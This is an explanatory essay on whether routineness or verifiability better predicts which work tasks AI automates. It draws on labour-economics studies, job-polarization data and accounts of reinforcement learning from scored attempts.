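# Does routineness or verifiability predict which tasks AI automates?

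## Routine, repetitive and verifiable tasks: what the words mean

Since the early 2000s, many labour economists have held that computers take over routine tasks, meaning tasks that can be written down as explicit rules. Since 2025, a number of AI researchers and some economists have argued that frontier AI instead takes over verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to judge right or wrong, whether or not anyone could state the rules for producing them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that whether machines can take over a task now depends on whether anyone can measure the result, and no longer on whether the task is routine.

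If routineness determines which tasks AI automates, a payroll clerk is more at risk than a mathematician. But if verifiability does, a mathematician who writes formal proofs, which a computer program can check line by line, may be at risk just as early as the clerk. The two accounts also differ on what people will have to check. An auditor can read the written rules that a machine follows, but an AI system that learned a task from scores on its attempts has no such rules, so people have to check its output instead.

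### Tasks, jobs and three outcomes

Both accounts concern tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor define a task as a "unit of work activity that produces output" (quoted in Sebastian and Biagi's 2018 review for the European Commission, *The Routine Biased Technical Change hypothesis*). A job bundles many different tasks. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) gives the example of a market research analyst, whose work includes routine data collection, complex statistical analysis, report writing and client presentations. Even if a theory correctly predicts that AI will take over the data collection, we can't infer from that alone what will happen to the analyst's job.

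Most American research on tasks relies on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Release 31.0 lists 18,838 task statements, and O*NET's *Task Statements* file links each to exactly one occupation. The statements are terse, and the same words can describe different work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which used language models to score O*NET tasks for how feasibly AI could learn them, gives the example of "prepare reports". This means formatting tables of numbers for a statistical assistant, but weighing qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties for a chief sustainability officer.

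"AI takes over a task" can mean three things. Lee (2026), in *Position*, separates capability (which tasks AI can perform at a given quality and cost) from realised use (which tasks people give it), and both from labour-market outcomes such as employment and wages. Capability doesn't imply use, because use also depends on costs, rules, managers' beliefs and workers' preferences.

Researchers often use exposure, an estimate of how much of a task or job AI could do or speed up. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known measure in 2024. Their annotators judged whether a language model, alone or with extra software built on it, could at least halve the time each O*NET task takes with no loss of quality. About 80% of the US workforce had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed by this measure, which describes what is feasible. In *AI and jobs*, a review of theory and evidence, del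 Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) criticise exposure measures for leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast anyone adopts the technology.

Adoption, the observed use of AI by workers or firms, takes two forms. In automation, AI does the task in place of a worker, as when it answers customer inquiries that human agents used to answer. In augmentation, the worker still does the task but with a better tool, as when software helps an accountant get through the same accounts faster.

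AI's effect on employment depends on more than whether it can do a task. Suppose AI can run a payroll. Whether a firm uses it depends on whether the wages saved cover the cost of setting it up. What then happens to payroll clerks depends on how much of their week they spent on the calculations, and on whether cheaper payroll services bring in more business. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give reasons like these for why their index does not forecast net employment.

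### Routine is not the same as repetitive

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), who introduced the routine account in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, call a task routine if it "can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". In everyday speech, by contrast, a routine task is a dull one that comes up often. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in the economists' sense. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a personal cheque are not, because most adults can do both without much effort but cannot explain how in enough detail for a programmer to write it down.

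A task can be repetitive without being routine, as when a bank clerk deciphers a thousand cheques a day, or routine without being repetitive, as when an accountant applies an obscure tax provision once in a career.

"Routine" and "repetitive" are often confused, in data as well as in talk. Sebastian and Biagi point out that questions about routine in worker surveys really measure how repetitive the work is, and that workers would struggle to judge whether a computer could do it anyway. O*NET's *Task Ratings* file at least rates how often workers do a task separately from how important it is. Wu, one of the three economists quoted at the start, ran the senses together in a talk at a Californian town hall. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, Wu (2026) summed up the old view as automation of repetitive work from the bottom of the organisation chart upwards, with education and prestige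 as protection. That common version of the idea is weaker than the one Autor and colleagues proposed. Their test for a routine task is whether anyone can state the procedure, and their examples include bookkeepers.

Using repetition as the measure of routineness can change a finding. In *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, tracked repetitive work in fifteen EU countries from 1995 to 2015. It found that employment moved away from the more repetitive occupations, which lowered average repetitiveness by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, but that workers' own reports of repetitiveness rose by 2.2 points over the same years.

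The meaning of "routine" can also drift as technology changes. Neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, now read handwriting, although nobody ever wrote down the rules. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say such formerly non-routine tasks have in effect become routine, since models can pick up implicit rules from large datasets. But if "routine" comes to mean whatever machines can do, then "machines take over routine tasks" is true by definition. The claim is testable only if "routine" keeps its original meaning, that a person could write the procedure down. Reading handwriting is still non-routine in that sense.

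### Three ways to check a result

Verifiability means how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge a finished result. The word covers three situations, and a task can be easy to verify in one and hard to verify in another.

AI developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when scoring is instant and takes almost no resources. A program can do the scoring if the task is machine-checkable, meaning that the result can be judged without any human judgment, as with software tests. Competition mathematics fits well because developers have the answer key. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which gave the verifiability account much of its vocabulary, notes that checking an answer against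 the key is trivial.

When the model is used on a problem nobody has solved before, there is no answer key. Yegon Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking a competition answer then becomes almost as hard as working it out. Human checking cost, the expert time and delay needed to judge the result, matters most at this stage. It can be low even where no program could give a dependable score. For example, anyone can see in seconds whether an illustration suits a newsletter. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code spread first. Checking can also take longer than the work itself, as fact-checking an essay may.

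Some answers can't be checked until the outcome is known, so the length of the wait matters. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population. A forecast of tomorrow's rain can't be checked when it is made, even by an expert, but the wait is only a day. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, makes a related distinction between easy-to-learn tasks and hard-to-learn ones, which depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of the outcome. Acemoglu expects smaller gains from AI on the hard-to-learn tasks.

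People can change how routine or verifiable a task is. Autor and colleagues note that a manual task that seems to need human adaptability can often be automated once someone controls the surroundings, as on an assembly line. Wei notes that reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but someone who first writes a good set of test cases can then check any number of solutions quickly. A label such as "non-routine" or "hard to verify" therefore describes a task as people currently organise it.

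### Four kinds of task

Crossing the two properties gives a grid. "Cheap to check" here means cheap compared with doing the task.

| | Cheap to check | Costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Running a payroll | Adding two 900-digit numbers; copying figures from paper forms |
| Non-routine | Writing a formal proof | Psychotherapy; business strategy |

Written rules determine a payroll from hours, pay rates and tax tables, and a program can reconcile the totals. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give payroll and timekeeping clerks 75 out of 100 on their index of how feasible it is to train AI by reinforcement learning, the third-highest score among 894 occupations.

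A formal proof is just as easy to check but harder to produce. Nobody can write down a practical procedure for proving an arbitrary new theorem. A program could in principle list every possible proof until one fits, but for any interesting theorem this would take far too long. A proof checker, however, can test every step of a candidate proof against the rules of logic. Much programming is also easier to check than to produce, wherever good tests exist.

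Psychotherapy and business strategy are neither routine nor verifiable. No rulebook produces a good session or a good strategy, and competent people disagree about whether a given one worked. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink use psychotherapy outcomes as their example of contested professional judgment, at the far end of a scale that starts with code that compiles. They describe chief executives' work as having subjective criteria for success and an environment that is hard to simulate. Although the outcomes of therapy are hard to verify, mental health counsellors as an occupation score slightly above the median on the index, partly because the index gives every physical task a zero, which lowers the median.

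Routine tasks that take a lot of work to check are the hardest to find, because whoever can write down the rules can run them again and compare the results. Wei's example is adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as long as doing the addition. The example is slightly artificial, since a computer does either almost instantly. Checking is harder when the inputs are not in the computer. To check figures copied from paper forms, a person has to go back and read the forms. Data entry keyers still rank highest on Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, at 76. This is compatible with the difficulty of checking their work, because a developer who has a stack of forms and their correct transcriptions can score thousands of practice attempts, even though an employer with a new stack has nothing to compare against.

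### Where the two ideas touch

Verifiable tasks also involve repetition, in the sense that the starting point must be repeatable. In his essay *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy sets three conditions for an AI system to practise a task: it must be possible to start afresh, make many attempts, and reward each one automatically. A mathematician proves a given theorem once, but a model can attempt the proof from the same blank page ten thousand times. A merger negotiation can't be practised this way, because nobody can return the other side to the state it was in before the first offer.

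Ordinary repetitiveness also matters. Building a training environment is a fixed expense, as Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink observe, so it pays off only for tasks that people perform at scale.

Measures of routineness and verifiability also overlap. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink average eight scores for each task, including one for verification and one for how alike the instances of the task are, a feature that rule-bound office work tends to have. Autor and colleagues measured routine cognitive work by whether a job calls for adapting to "set limits, tolerances and standards", and someone can check whether a worker has met a set tolerance. Eurofound's index of standardisation likewise counts numerical targets and precise quality standards. Some correlation between routineness and verifiability is therefore built into the data.

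### Where the two accounts disagree

AI should automate payroll early and psychotherapy late whether routineness or verifiability is the better predictor, so a study that finds AI doing clerical work but not therapy can't show which account is right.

The routineness and verifiability accounts make different predictions about formal proof. Autor and colleagues placed problem-solving among the tasks in which computers complement workers. On their account, mathematicians keep the proving, machines take over the surrounding calculation, and demand for mathematicians holds up or rises. They did add "(yet)" to their statement that such tasks resist computerisation. If verifiability predicts automation, AI should become good at proofs early, and Karpathy allows that it may surpass the best human experts on such tasks. Catalini and colleagues extend the argument to wages, which they expect to fall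 towards the cost of the computing that replaces workers in complex but fully measurable work.

The predictions reverse for routine tasks that are hard to check. The routine account predicts that machines will take them over as soon as the machines are cheap enough. The verifiability account predicts that AI will be slower to automate them, because a user has to redo the work to trust the result. However, ordinary software took over many of these tasks decades ago, and a pocket calculator's success at sums is not evidence about AI. Karpathy grants that in the 1980s the best predictor of what computers would take over was whether someone could specify the task, and he claims verifiability as the predictor only for the kind of computing that has followed. The informative cases are rule-bound tasks that ordinary software did not take over, such as copying from paper or applying a written policy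 to a messy claim file. The test is whether AI automates these before or after non-routine tasks that are easy to check.

The accounts also address different outcomes. Autor and colleagues tested theirs on the mix of tasks in American jobs between 1960 and 1998, whereas Wei and Karpathy write about what AI can be trained to do. An AI system that proves a hard theorem is evidence against the routine account as a forecast of what AI can do, but the effect on mathematicians' employment would still be unknown.

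## The case that AI takes routine tasks first

American firms that adopted computers in the late twentieth century also hired more university graduates. Economists called this skill-biased technical change, but Autor and colleagues complained that this interpretation "merely labels the correlation". They proposed the routine account to explain what computers do that makes graduates more useful.

### Rules and falling prices

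Their explanation starts with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched into cards. By 2003, machines were vastly faster and the real price of computing had fallen more than a trillion-fold, but computers still followed stored instructions that fixed in advance what to do in each situation. Firms would therefore use computers instead of people wherever someone could write the instructions, and would do so more as computing got cheaper.

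Autor and colleagues sorted work into four groups and predicted a different effect of computers on each.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (bank tellers). Computers replace many workers. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
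| Manual | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace many workers. | Cleaning buildings, driving trucks. Little effect either way. |

Automating the information processing in the top left cell was new. Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, but earlier office technology had increased the need for people to process information, and the number of clerks rose rapidly in the nineteenth century. Computers also increased the demand for processed information, but they could do the processing themselves. In the top right cell, human judgment becomes more valuable when information is easier to get. For example, a lawyer who can search every relevant case does better legal research.

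The model behind these predictions fits on one line:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here Q is output, R is routine work done by people, C is routine work done by computers, and N is non-routine work. β, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. Because R and C are added together, an employer won't pay a person more for a routine task than a computer would cost, so the routine wage falls in step with the price of computing. Non-routine work multiplies the routine total, so an hour of it produces more when people and computers together do more routine work. If β is one half, a 1% fall in the price of computing lowers the routine wage by 1% and raises the non-routine wage by about 1%. Some workers then switch to non-routine tasks. Firms use more routine work in total, but people do less of it and computers do more.

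*Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), applies the same reasoning to AI with a calculation by the economists Jones and Tonetti. In it, AI makes software production, which is about 2% of GDP, infinitely productive. If the tasks in an economy are poor substitutes for one another, total output rises by only about 2%, because all the other work still takes as long as before. People who do that other work stay scarce and valuable, but only while some tasks need people. Once machines can do every task, a person's work is worth no more than the computing it saves, however rich the economy becomes.

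### What happened to American jobs

Autor and colleagues tested the theory by measuring what people did at work in each decade. They combined the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, in which US government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations, with census and survey data on how many people held each job. They converted the ratings to percentiles of the 1960 distribution, so the average for each kind of task in that year is 50.

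| Kind of task | 1960 | 1970 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 50.0 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | 50.0 | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | 50.0 | 46.2 | 41.3 |

The timing supports the theory. Both kinds of routine work were growing in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, and both had fallen well below their 1970 level by 1998. In the 1990s, nearly three-quarters of the fall in routine cognitive work took place within industries, so it did not happen mainly because industries with many clerks shrank. The same shifts appeared among workers at every level of education, so the spread of university degrees can't be the main cause. Autor and colleagues calculate that task changes account for about 60% of the rise in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998.

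They also tested whether routineness predicts computer adoption across 140 industries. On average, when the routine share of an industry's tasks was ten percentage points higher in 1960, the share of its workers who used a computer in 1997 was about 13 points higher. The relationship is statistically strong, but the 1960 routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries, so it was a poor predictor for any single industry.

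### Turning routineness into a number

Later researchers wanted a single score for each occupation. When Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, studied the loss of middle-paid jobs in Western Europe, they used the routine task intensity index from a 2013 paper by Autor and David Dorn. As Goos and colleagues explain, the index first reduces the five ratings to three. The routine score averages the rating for work to set limits, tolerances and standards with one for finger dexterity. The abstract score averages ratings for planning and for mathematics, and the manual score is a rating for coordination of eye, hand and foot. The formula is:

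RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

As an illustration, a bookkeeper might score 9 for routine, 1 for manual and 3 for abstract work on a scale from 1 to 10. The logarithms are 2.20, 0 and 1.10, so RTI is 2.20 − 0 − 1.10 = 1.10. Researchers then rescale the RTI scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across occupations.

The index is in effect a ratio, so it measures how routine a job is relative to its other demands. An undemanding job with ratings of 3, 1 and 1 also scores 1.10, although it involves only a third as much routine work as the bookkeeper's. A job can therefore score high either because it involves a lot of routine work or because it involves very little other work.

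Economists and sociologists have disputed nearly every other part of the measurement. Jeong and Lee (2024), in *Measuring Routine and Cognitive Task Indices Using Large Language Models*, report about six rival methods, some of which predict changes in employment better than others. Some of the methods use worker surveys. Another uses 96 of the 162 variables in O*NET, so the researcher must decide how much weight to give each.

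Critics say the original ratings leave out repetitiveness, but the 2003 definition never required a routine task to be repetitive. A complaint that is harder to answer is that the ratings treat finger dexterity as a sign of routine work. Surgeons need nimble fingers, yet nobody can write down rules for most operations.

Jeong and Lee used a newer method, asking two language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to score 23,825 task descriptions from 0 (non-routine) to 1 (routine) and averaging the results. The models disagreed on some tasks. For preparing page layouts and typography instructions for a printer, one gave 0.4 because layouts need judgment, and the other gave 0.7 because most of the work is marking up and pasting. Averaging hides such disagreements behind a middling score. A more serious problem is that the models were told to give a 1 only to tasks that current technology can do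 without human oversight, which makes the claim that AI takes routine tasks first true by definition.

### The loss of middle-paid jobs

In rich countries, office clerks and machine operators in the middle of the pay scale did much of the routine work. Managers at the top and cleaners at the bottom did mostly non-routine work. If computers replaced routine workers, employment should have shrunk in the middle and grown at both ends, a pattern economists call job polarization.

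Goos and colleagues found polarization across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. Employment in four low-paid and eight high-paid groups of occupations grew relative to nine middle-paid groups. They show that this trend was steady, so recessions do not explain it. Offshoring was a rival explanation, since work that follows written rules is also easier to send abroad. The correlation between RTI and a measure of how easily an occupation's work can be moved abroad was 0.46. In an earlier version of the paper, Goos and colleagues weighed the two explanations and concluded that routineness mattered most and that offshoring played some part.

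Whether employment shifted from middle-ranked jobs to those at the top and bottom depends partly on how researchers rank jobs. In Britain the pattern appears when they rank jobs by earnings, but when they rank them by education or prestige, employment moves up the scale. Office clerk and production jobs declined under either ranking, as the routine account predicts. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, disputes the claim that these shifts in employment also drove changes in relative pay between occupations, because it found little or no connection. If the institute is right, the routine account may still describe which tasks machines took over, but it does not explain wages.

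Evidence from before the computer era raises another doubt about the routine account. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) compares the text of patents since the mid-nineteenth century with descriptions of what each occupation did at the time. New technology affected middle-paid occupations most after 1980, but there are signs of the same pattern between 1910 and 1960, which office computers cannot have caused. Another result supports the routine account. Before the computer era, employment tended to rise in occupations whose cognitive tasks resembled new inventions, but since the 1960s it has tended to fall, which suggests that the later machines substituted for office work.

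*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) tested the mechanism on individual workers. It used GPT-4 to label tasks as routine or non-routine, matched the tasks to breakthrough patents, and followed workers' earnings in US Social Security records from 1978 to 2016. Workers whose routine tasks resembled a new technology earned less afterwards, whether they worked in factories or offices and whether or not they had a degree. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employer and took a large pay cut, in most cases probably after losing their jobs.

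Technology related to non-routine tasks raised the total wage bill, as the theory predicts, but mostly because firms hired more people. New entrants earned more, while workers already in the occupation earned somewhat less, especially if they were older or better paid than their peers. Kogan and colleagues infer that new tools make some existing skills obsolete. So when computers raise the value of non-routine work, the people already doing it may not benefit.

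### Polanyi's paradox

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software, which needs a programmer who can state the rules. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi explained why much work doesn't meet that condition: "We can know more than we can tell." A driver, for example, can't learn to steer by studying the theory of the car. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, and Autor and colleagues treated it as the limit of automation.

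Machine learning gets past this boundary because it doesn't need explicit rules. To teach a program to read handwritten cheques, developers collect many images of cheques, each labelled with the correct amount. The program guesses an amount, compares it with the label, and adjusts millions of internal numbers to make its next guess slightly closer. After enough examples, it can read cheques it has never seen, using a procedure encoded somewhere in those numbers. Autor now draws the same distinction between traditional software, which handles explicit knowledge, and AI, which reaches the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice.

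The 2003 paper allowed for this possibility. Autor and colleagues wrote that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present", and in a footnote they described neural networks as still in development. Speech recognition at the time could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation. They also quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who observed in 1999 that idioms and metaphors caused language programs to fail.

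Idioms are no longer an obstacle, and some tasks in the table's top right cell now look quite different. Autor's slides include a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks typical of their occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT took 17 minutes on average instead of 27, and evaluators gave their work higher grades. A third of the people with access said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unedited. In those cases ChatGPT did nearly all of the writing, though such writing is non-routine by the 2003 definition.

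The model still holds under machine learning because its formula requires only that computers can do a task, not that the task follows rules. Machine learning moves tasks from N to R, and the consequences for wages follow as before. In 2003 an economist could predict whether a computer would take over a task by asking whether anyone knew the rules for it, but with machine learning that is no longer enough to make the prediction.

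### Volume and fixed costs

Even if AI does not need tasks to follow explicit rules, setup costs are a reason to expect it to automate standardised office work first. To use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using other software, a firm has to connect it to the firm's records, set its permissions, test it and retrain staff. Most of that expense is the same whether the agent handles a hundred cases or a million, so the cost per case is lower for high-volume work.

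High volume can outweigh a much larger saving per case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer pays $200,000 to set up an agent for small travel claims. A clerk costs $6 per claim and the agent $1. The agent gets 2% of claims wrong and each mistake costs $50 to fix, which adds another $1 per claim. The insurer therefore saves $4 per claim and recovers its investment after 50,000 claims, perhaps within a year. If it instead spent the same sum on an agent that negotiated commercial contracts and saved $500 on each, at a hundred contracts a year it would need four years to recover the investment, by which time it might have replaced the software.

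High volume also supplies examples. Machines that learn from examples instead of rules need many good ones, and an insurer has a large archive of settled claims. The insurer can also use those claims to estimate how often the agent fails. If the agent makes 100 mistakes on 5,000 past claims, the insurer can be confident that the true error rate is between about 1.6% and 2.4%. If a firm has only 20 past contracts and the agent handles all of them correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. At that rate, even the travel claims would lose money, because mistakes would cost an average of $7 per claim and the agent saves only $5 per claim before mistakes.

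The fixed-cost argument is a good one about adoption, but it supports a different claim from the one Autor and colleagues made in 2003. High volume favours automating repetitive tasks, whether or not anyone can state their rules. Reading screening scans is medical diagnosis, which they classed as non-routine, yet a hospital may read tens of thousands of scans a year and record what happened to the patients. On the fixed-cost argument, reading scans should be among the first tasks automated, and applying an obscure tax provision among the last, however clear its rules.

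The argument also depends on being able to check the work. The insurer can estimate its agent's error rate only if someone has already judged the past claims correctly, or can do so with little effort. An agent trained on a large archive of unchecked decisions would learn to copy the clerks, including their mistakes.

Fixed costs also matter less for general-purpose tools. The professionals in the writing experiment saved time with just a chat window and no integration. A worker can use a chatbot for a one-off task because its developer has already paid for training and spread that cost over all its users. The case that AI takes standardised work first is therefore strongest for agents built into a company's systems, and much weaker for what employees do with AI on their own.

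### Exposure is not replacement

The main difficulty for the view that AI will repeat the pattern of the computer era is that high-wage jobs appear to be the most exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared exposure measures from several studies and found that they converge on these jobs. If AI mainly threatened routine work, middle-wage occupations should be the most exposed, as they were to earlier software. In rich countries, 5.5% of jobs are in the most exposed group, compared with 0.4% in poor countries.

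Defenders of the routine account can reply that high exposure need not mean replacement, because faster tools may make a worker more valuable. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether exposure helps or harms workers. Autor makes a similar point by comparing accounting with ride-hailing. Machines took over accountants' supporting tasks, and accountants kept their expertise. Ride-hailing drivers still drive, but navigation software has made their knowledge of the streets much less valuable. An exposure score doesn't distinguish these cases, because both jobs contain tasks that software can do.

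Liu and colleagues argue that whether a technology replaces workers or helps them depends on how its effects spread across the tasks of a job, as well as how much of the job it affects on average. Automatic telephone switching did nearly everything that operators did, and demand for operators collapsed. A tool that files expense reports for academic economists affects one small part of their job and frees time for research. In their historical data, when two occupations had the same average exposure, the one with exposure concentrated in fewer tasks kept more of its employment. A highly paid professional with many varied duties might therefore have high exposure and still be safe.

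The reply implies that some professionals are protected, but the forecast for jobs is still nearly the opposite of the one Autor and colleagues made for computers. When Liu and colleagues apply their model to AI, they predict a partial reversal of the twentieth-century trend, with demand shifting towards occupations that pay less and require less education. They assume that AI will automate cognitive tasks that need little prior experience, much as earlier machines took over manual ones. This assumption is close to the routine account's view of which tasks go first within a job. The forecasts for jobs differ because simple cognitive tasks now make up part of many well-paid occupations but hardly any of a cleaner's work.

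## The case that AI takes machine-checkable tasks first

The program that learned to read cheques needed thousands of cheques that people had already read correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and people only have to supply a way of scoring them. The case that AI will take machine-checkable tasks first, whether or not anyone can write down their rules, starts from this difference.

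### Learning from scores

In each training cycle, the model receives a problem, such as a request for code that sorts a list of dates, and writes several attempts. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A program scores them, perhaps giving 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it fails any. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make attempts with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

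The basic rule for the adjustment is the policy gradient:

new θ = θ + (α/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − b) × ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ is the set of parameters, x is the problem and yᵢ is one of the N attempts. π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and ∇log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make it more likely. Rᵢ is the attempt's score, b is the average score of the group, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. The update multiplies each attempt's direction by how far the attempt scored above or below average, adds up the results, and moves the parameters a little way in the combined direction. Without the logarithm, common attempts would count for too much because they turn up in the sample more often.

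Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average score is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing a success, while a group of 256 has about a 92% chance.

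Groups that large are practical only if scoring is fast. Suppose training takes a million scored attempts. A program that takes one second per attempt could score them all in under three hours on a hundred machines. An expert who takes ten minutes per attempt would need more than 80 years of full-time work.

When a model is trained on a machine-checkable task, its score depends only on the result, so nobody has to explain how to reach it. Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can tell, therefore matters much less. The model also isn't copying anyone, so it can become better at the task than the people who built the test.

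### Verifier's law

In July 2025 Jason Wei turned this reasoning into a forecast. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* claims that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense. The table gives each condition's role in training and an example of a task that doesn't meet it.

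| Condition | Role in training | A task that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good | Different scorers reward the same attempts | Choosing a name for a company |
| Fast: checking takes seconds | The model can go through the cycle many times a day | Testing whether a paint lasts twenty years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Each problem can have hundreds of attempts | Trying out recipes in one kitchen |
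| Low noise: the score closely tracks quality | The adjustments go in the right direction | Judging a headline by a handful of clicks |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | A near miss earns more than a hopeless attempt | Opening a combination lock |

Most tests that AI researchers use don't meet the last condition, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wei notes that developers can meet it by averaging over many problems, so that a model that solves 37 out of 100 scores higher than one that solves 36.

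Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also observes, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few results on hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The popular benchmarks would look the same even if AI had improved just as fast on those tasks.

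Another weakness is the phrase "possible to solve", which lets a defender dismiss any easily checked task that AI keeps failing at as impossible. A fair test would use tasks that people have already done, or a forecast with a date. Wei predicts that any solvable problem that meets all five conditions will be solved within a few years, and the speed of progress in mathematics and programming since then fits that prediction.

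Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can instantly check whether the eleven fit without overlapping, and the solutions can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon. Overfitting, where a system does well on the problems it practised and badly on new ones, is usually a concern in machine learning, but it doesn't matter for AlphaEvolve because the practice problem is the one people want solved.

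Most work is different, because a company wants a model that can handle next week's problems too. In *Rethinking Verifiability*, Yegon Kim contrasts AlphaEvolve, which needs a checker for the actual problem, with a model trained on competition mathematics, which needs answers only to its practice problems. After training, the model can work on problems with no answer key. Kim adds that the training rewards a model for noticing and abandoning a wrong line of reasoning, since doing so raises its score. AI can therefore become good at a task that nobody can check automatically, if similar tasks are checkable and the skill carries over.

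### Specifying the goal instead of the steps

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy reached a similar conclusion from the history of computing. He uses "Software 1.0" for programs in which people write out every step. In "Software 2.0", people specify only an objective, such as accuracy at sorting images or a reward for each successful attempt, and an automatic search adjusts a neural network until it does well on that objective. He writes that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify.

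People still have to specify something, and the checker is often an ordinary program. A proof checker follows explicit rules, so checking a formal proof is a routine task in the economists' sense, even though finding the proof isn't. In Autor's terms, Karpathy's claim is that AI takes over tasks whose results a routine procedure can check. Those tasks include nearly everything ordinary software could already do, so the two accounts differ mainly on what else machines will take over.

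Karpathy expects slower progress on creative and strategic work, and on tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense. For these, AI has to rely on imitating people, or on skills that happen to carry over from tasks it could practise. But imitation has turned out to be powerful. The professionals in the 2023 writing experiment worked faster and better with ChatGPT, although no program can tell whether a press release is any good. The model had learned mostly by predicting the next word in human-written text. Developers then refined such models with human ratings. Kim explains that they train a second model to predict these ratings and use its predictions as scores.

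Machine-checkability therefore can't explain how AI became a competent writer. It better explains why AI has gone further in some fields than others, and in particular where it may outperform the best human experts, which a model that only imitates people has no obvious way to do.

### Easy-to-learn and hard-to-learn tasks

Daron Acemoglu had already made a version of this argument about economic growth. *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which began as a 2024 working paper, describes hard-to-learn tasks as lacking an objective measure of success, much like Wei's hard-to-verify tasks. They also depend on context, which is a separate obstacle. A sales manager can measure revenue exactly, yet whether a customer buys may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded.

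Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of GDP and cut their cost by 13%, productivity would rise by 0.65%. Using figures from existing studies, he gets a rise of at most 0.66% over ten years.

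Those studies mostly measured AI on easy-to-learn tasks. Acemoglu therefore sorted the exposed tasks into easy and hard ones and allowed for smaller savings on the hard ones, which lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%. If AI saves a quarter as much on hard tasks as on easy ones, hard tasks would have to make up about 26% of the affected work to produce that drop.

The adjustment lowers an already low estimate by only a fifth. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critical essay, points out that the estimate amounts to about 0.06% a year, while many other economists forecast very large effects. Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI affects and how much it saves, and Acemoglu took both numbers from studies of models that are now old. The estimate may be far too low even if the division into easy and hard tasks is correct.

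### Data that work leaves behind

Acemoglu treats the material AI can learn a task from as fixed. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model how that material grows. In their economy, people or machines do each task, whichever costs less. A machine's productivity at a task rises with the amount of data on it, and doing the task creates more data.

Farboodi and colleagues write that labour "trains its own replacement". Suppose a call-centre worker earns $30 an hour and handles ten calls an hour, which costs the firm $3 a call. An hour of computing costs $5, and at first the AI handles only one call an hour properly, so it costs $5 a call. The firm keeps the worker and records the calls. Once training on the recordings lets the AI handle two calls an hour, its cost falls to $2.50 a call and the firm switches. The AI's own calls then add to the data and lower the cost further.

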